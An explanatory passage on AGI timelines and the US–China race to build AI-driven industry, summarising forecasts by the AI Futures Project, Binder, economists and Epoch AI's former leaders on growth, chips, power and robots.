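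Even if advanced AI arrived early, the industrial race could continue into the 2030s. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Binder's estimates imply that electricity generation would not double until about the end of 2031. Much of the build-out would therefore happen in the early 2030s, when the AI Futures Project thinks China could be making significant numbers of its own chips. Kokotajlo expects physical embodiment and infrastructure to become the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him.

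Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the finished model, which would let it start its own industrial explosion sooner. The United States could therefore use its advantage in compute to build the first AGI, and China could still build more factories with the technology. To lead in both, the United States would have to use its head start before China caught up, either by designing much better robots and factories or by stopping China from using its own.

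The group wants AI companies to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement, which complicates its timing argument. If only the United States paused, the decisive years could move into the period when the group expects China to be stronger. Two of the group's members, Thomas Larson and Romeo Dean, discuss a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 in *Buying Into the Singularity*, along with China's lack of the most advanced lithography machines and a widening compute gap. If that gap keeps widening, a delay would help China less than the group's earlier argument suggests.

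### The case for slower change

Many people who follow AI closely expect these events later or not at all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates a slightly less than 50% chance that an AI system able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, which would give China a few more years to expand its chip production.

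Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Forethought acknowledges. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that earlier technologies transformed life without causing explosive growth. The fastest growth on record came in countries catching up with richer ones, not from a sudden increase in intelligence. Tasks that machines do badly can also hold back the rest of an economy.

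Binder replies that a few such tasks would only delay an explosion. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument is more convincing for packing boxes than for repairing a chip factory, because it assumes that workers can switch jobs and that the task doesn't depend on something scarce, such as approval from a regulator or the experience of a few specialists.

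Institutions could also slow automation. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* expects disputes inside companies over customers' data and who is liable for mistakes. The speaker also doubts that reaching the frontier first is enough to win, because a country needs data centres and power to use its models throughout the economy. Binder expects a few years of such delays but thinks competition would defeat any attempt to stop automation permanently. If China allowed it and the United States did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base.

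Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, set out a much longer timetable in the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They think the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because it singles out one part of a much wider change. On their timetable, today's lead in robots would be a poor guide to which country will lead in robot-built industry. China's robot stock doubled in the three years after 2021, and the United States, India or another country would have time to build up its industry in the same way before the 2050s.
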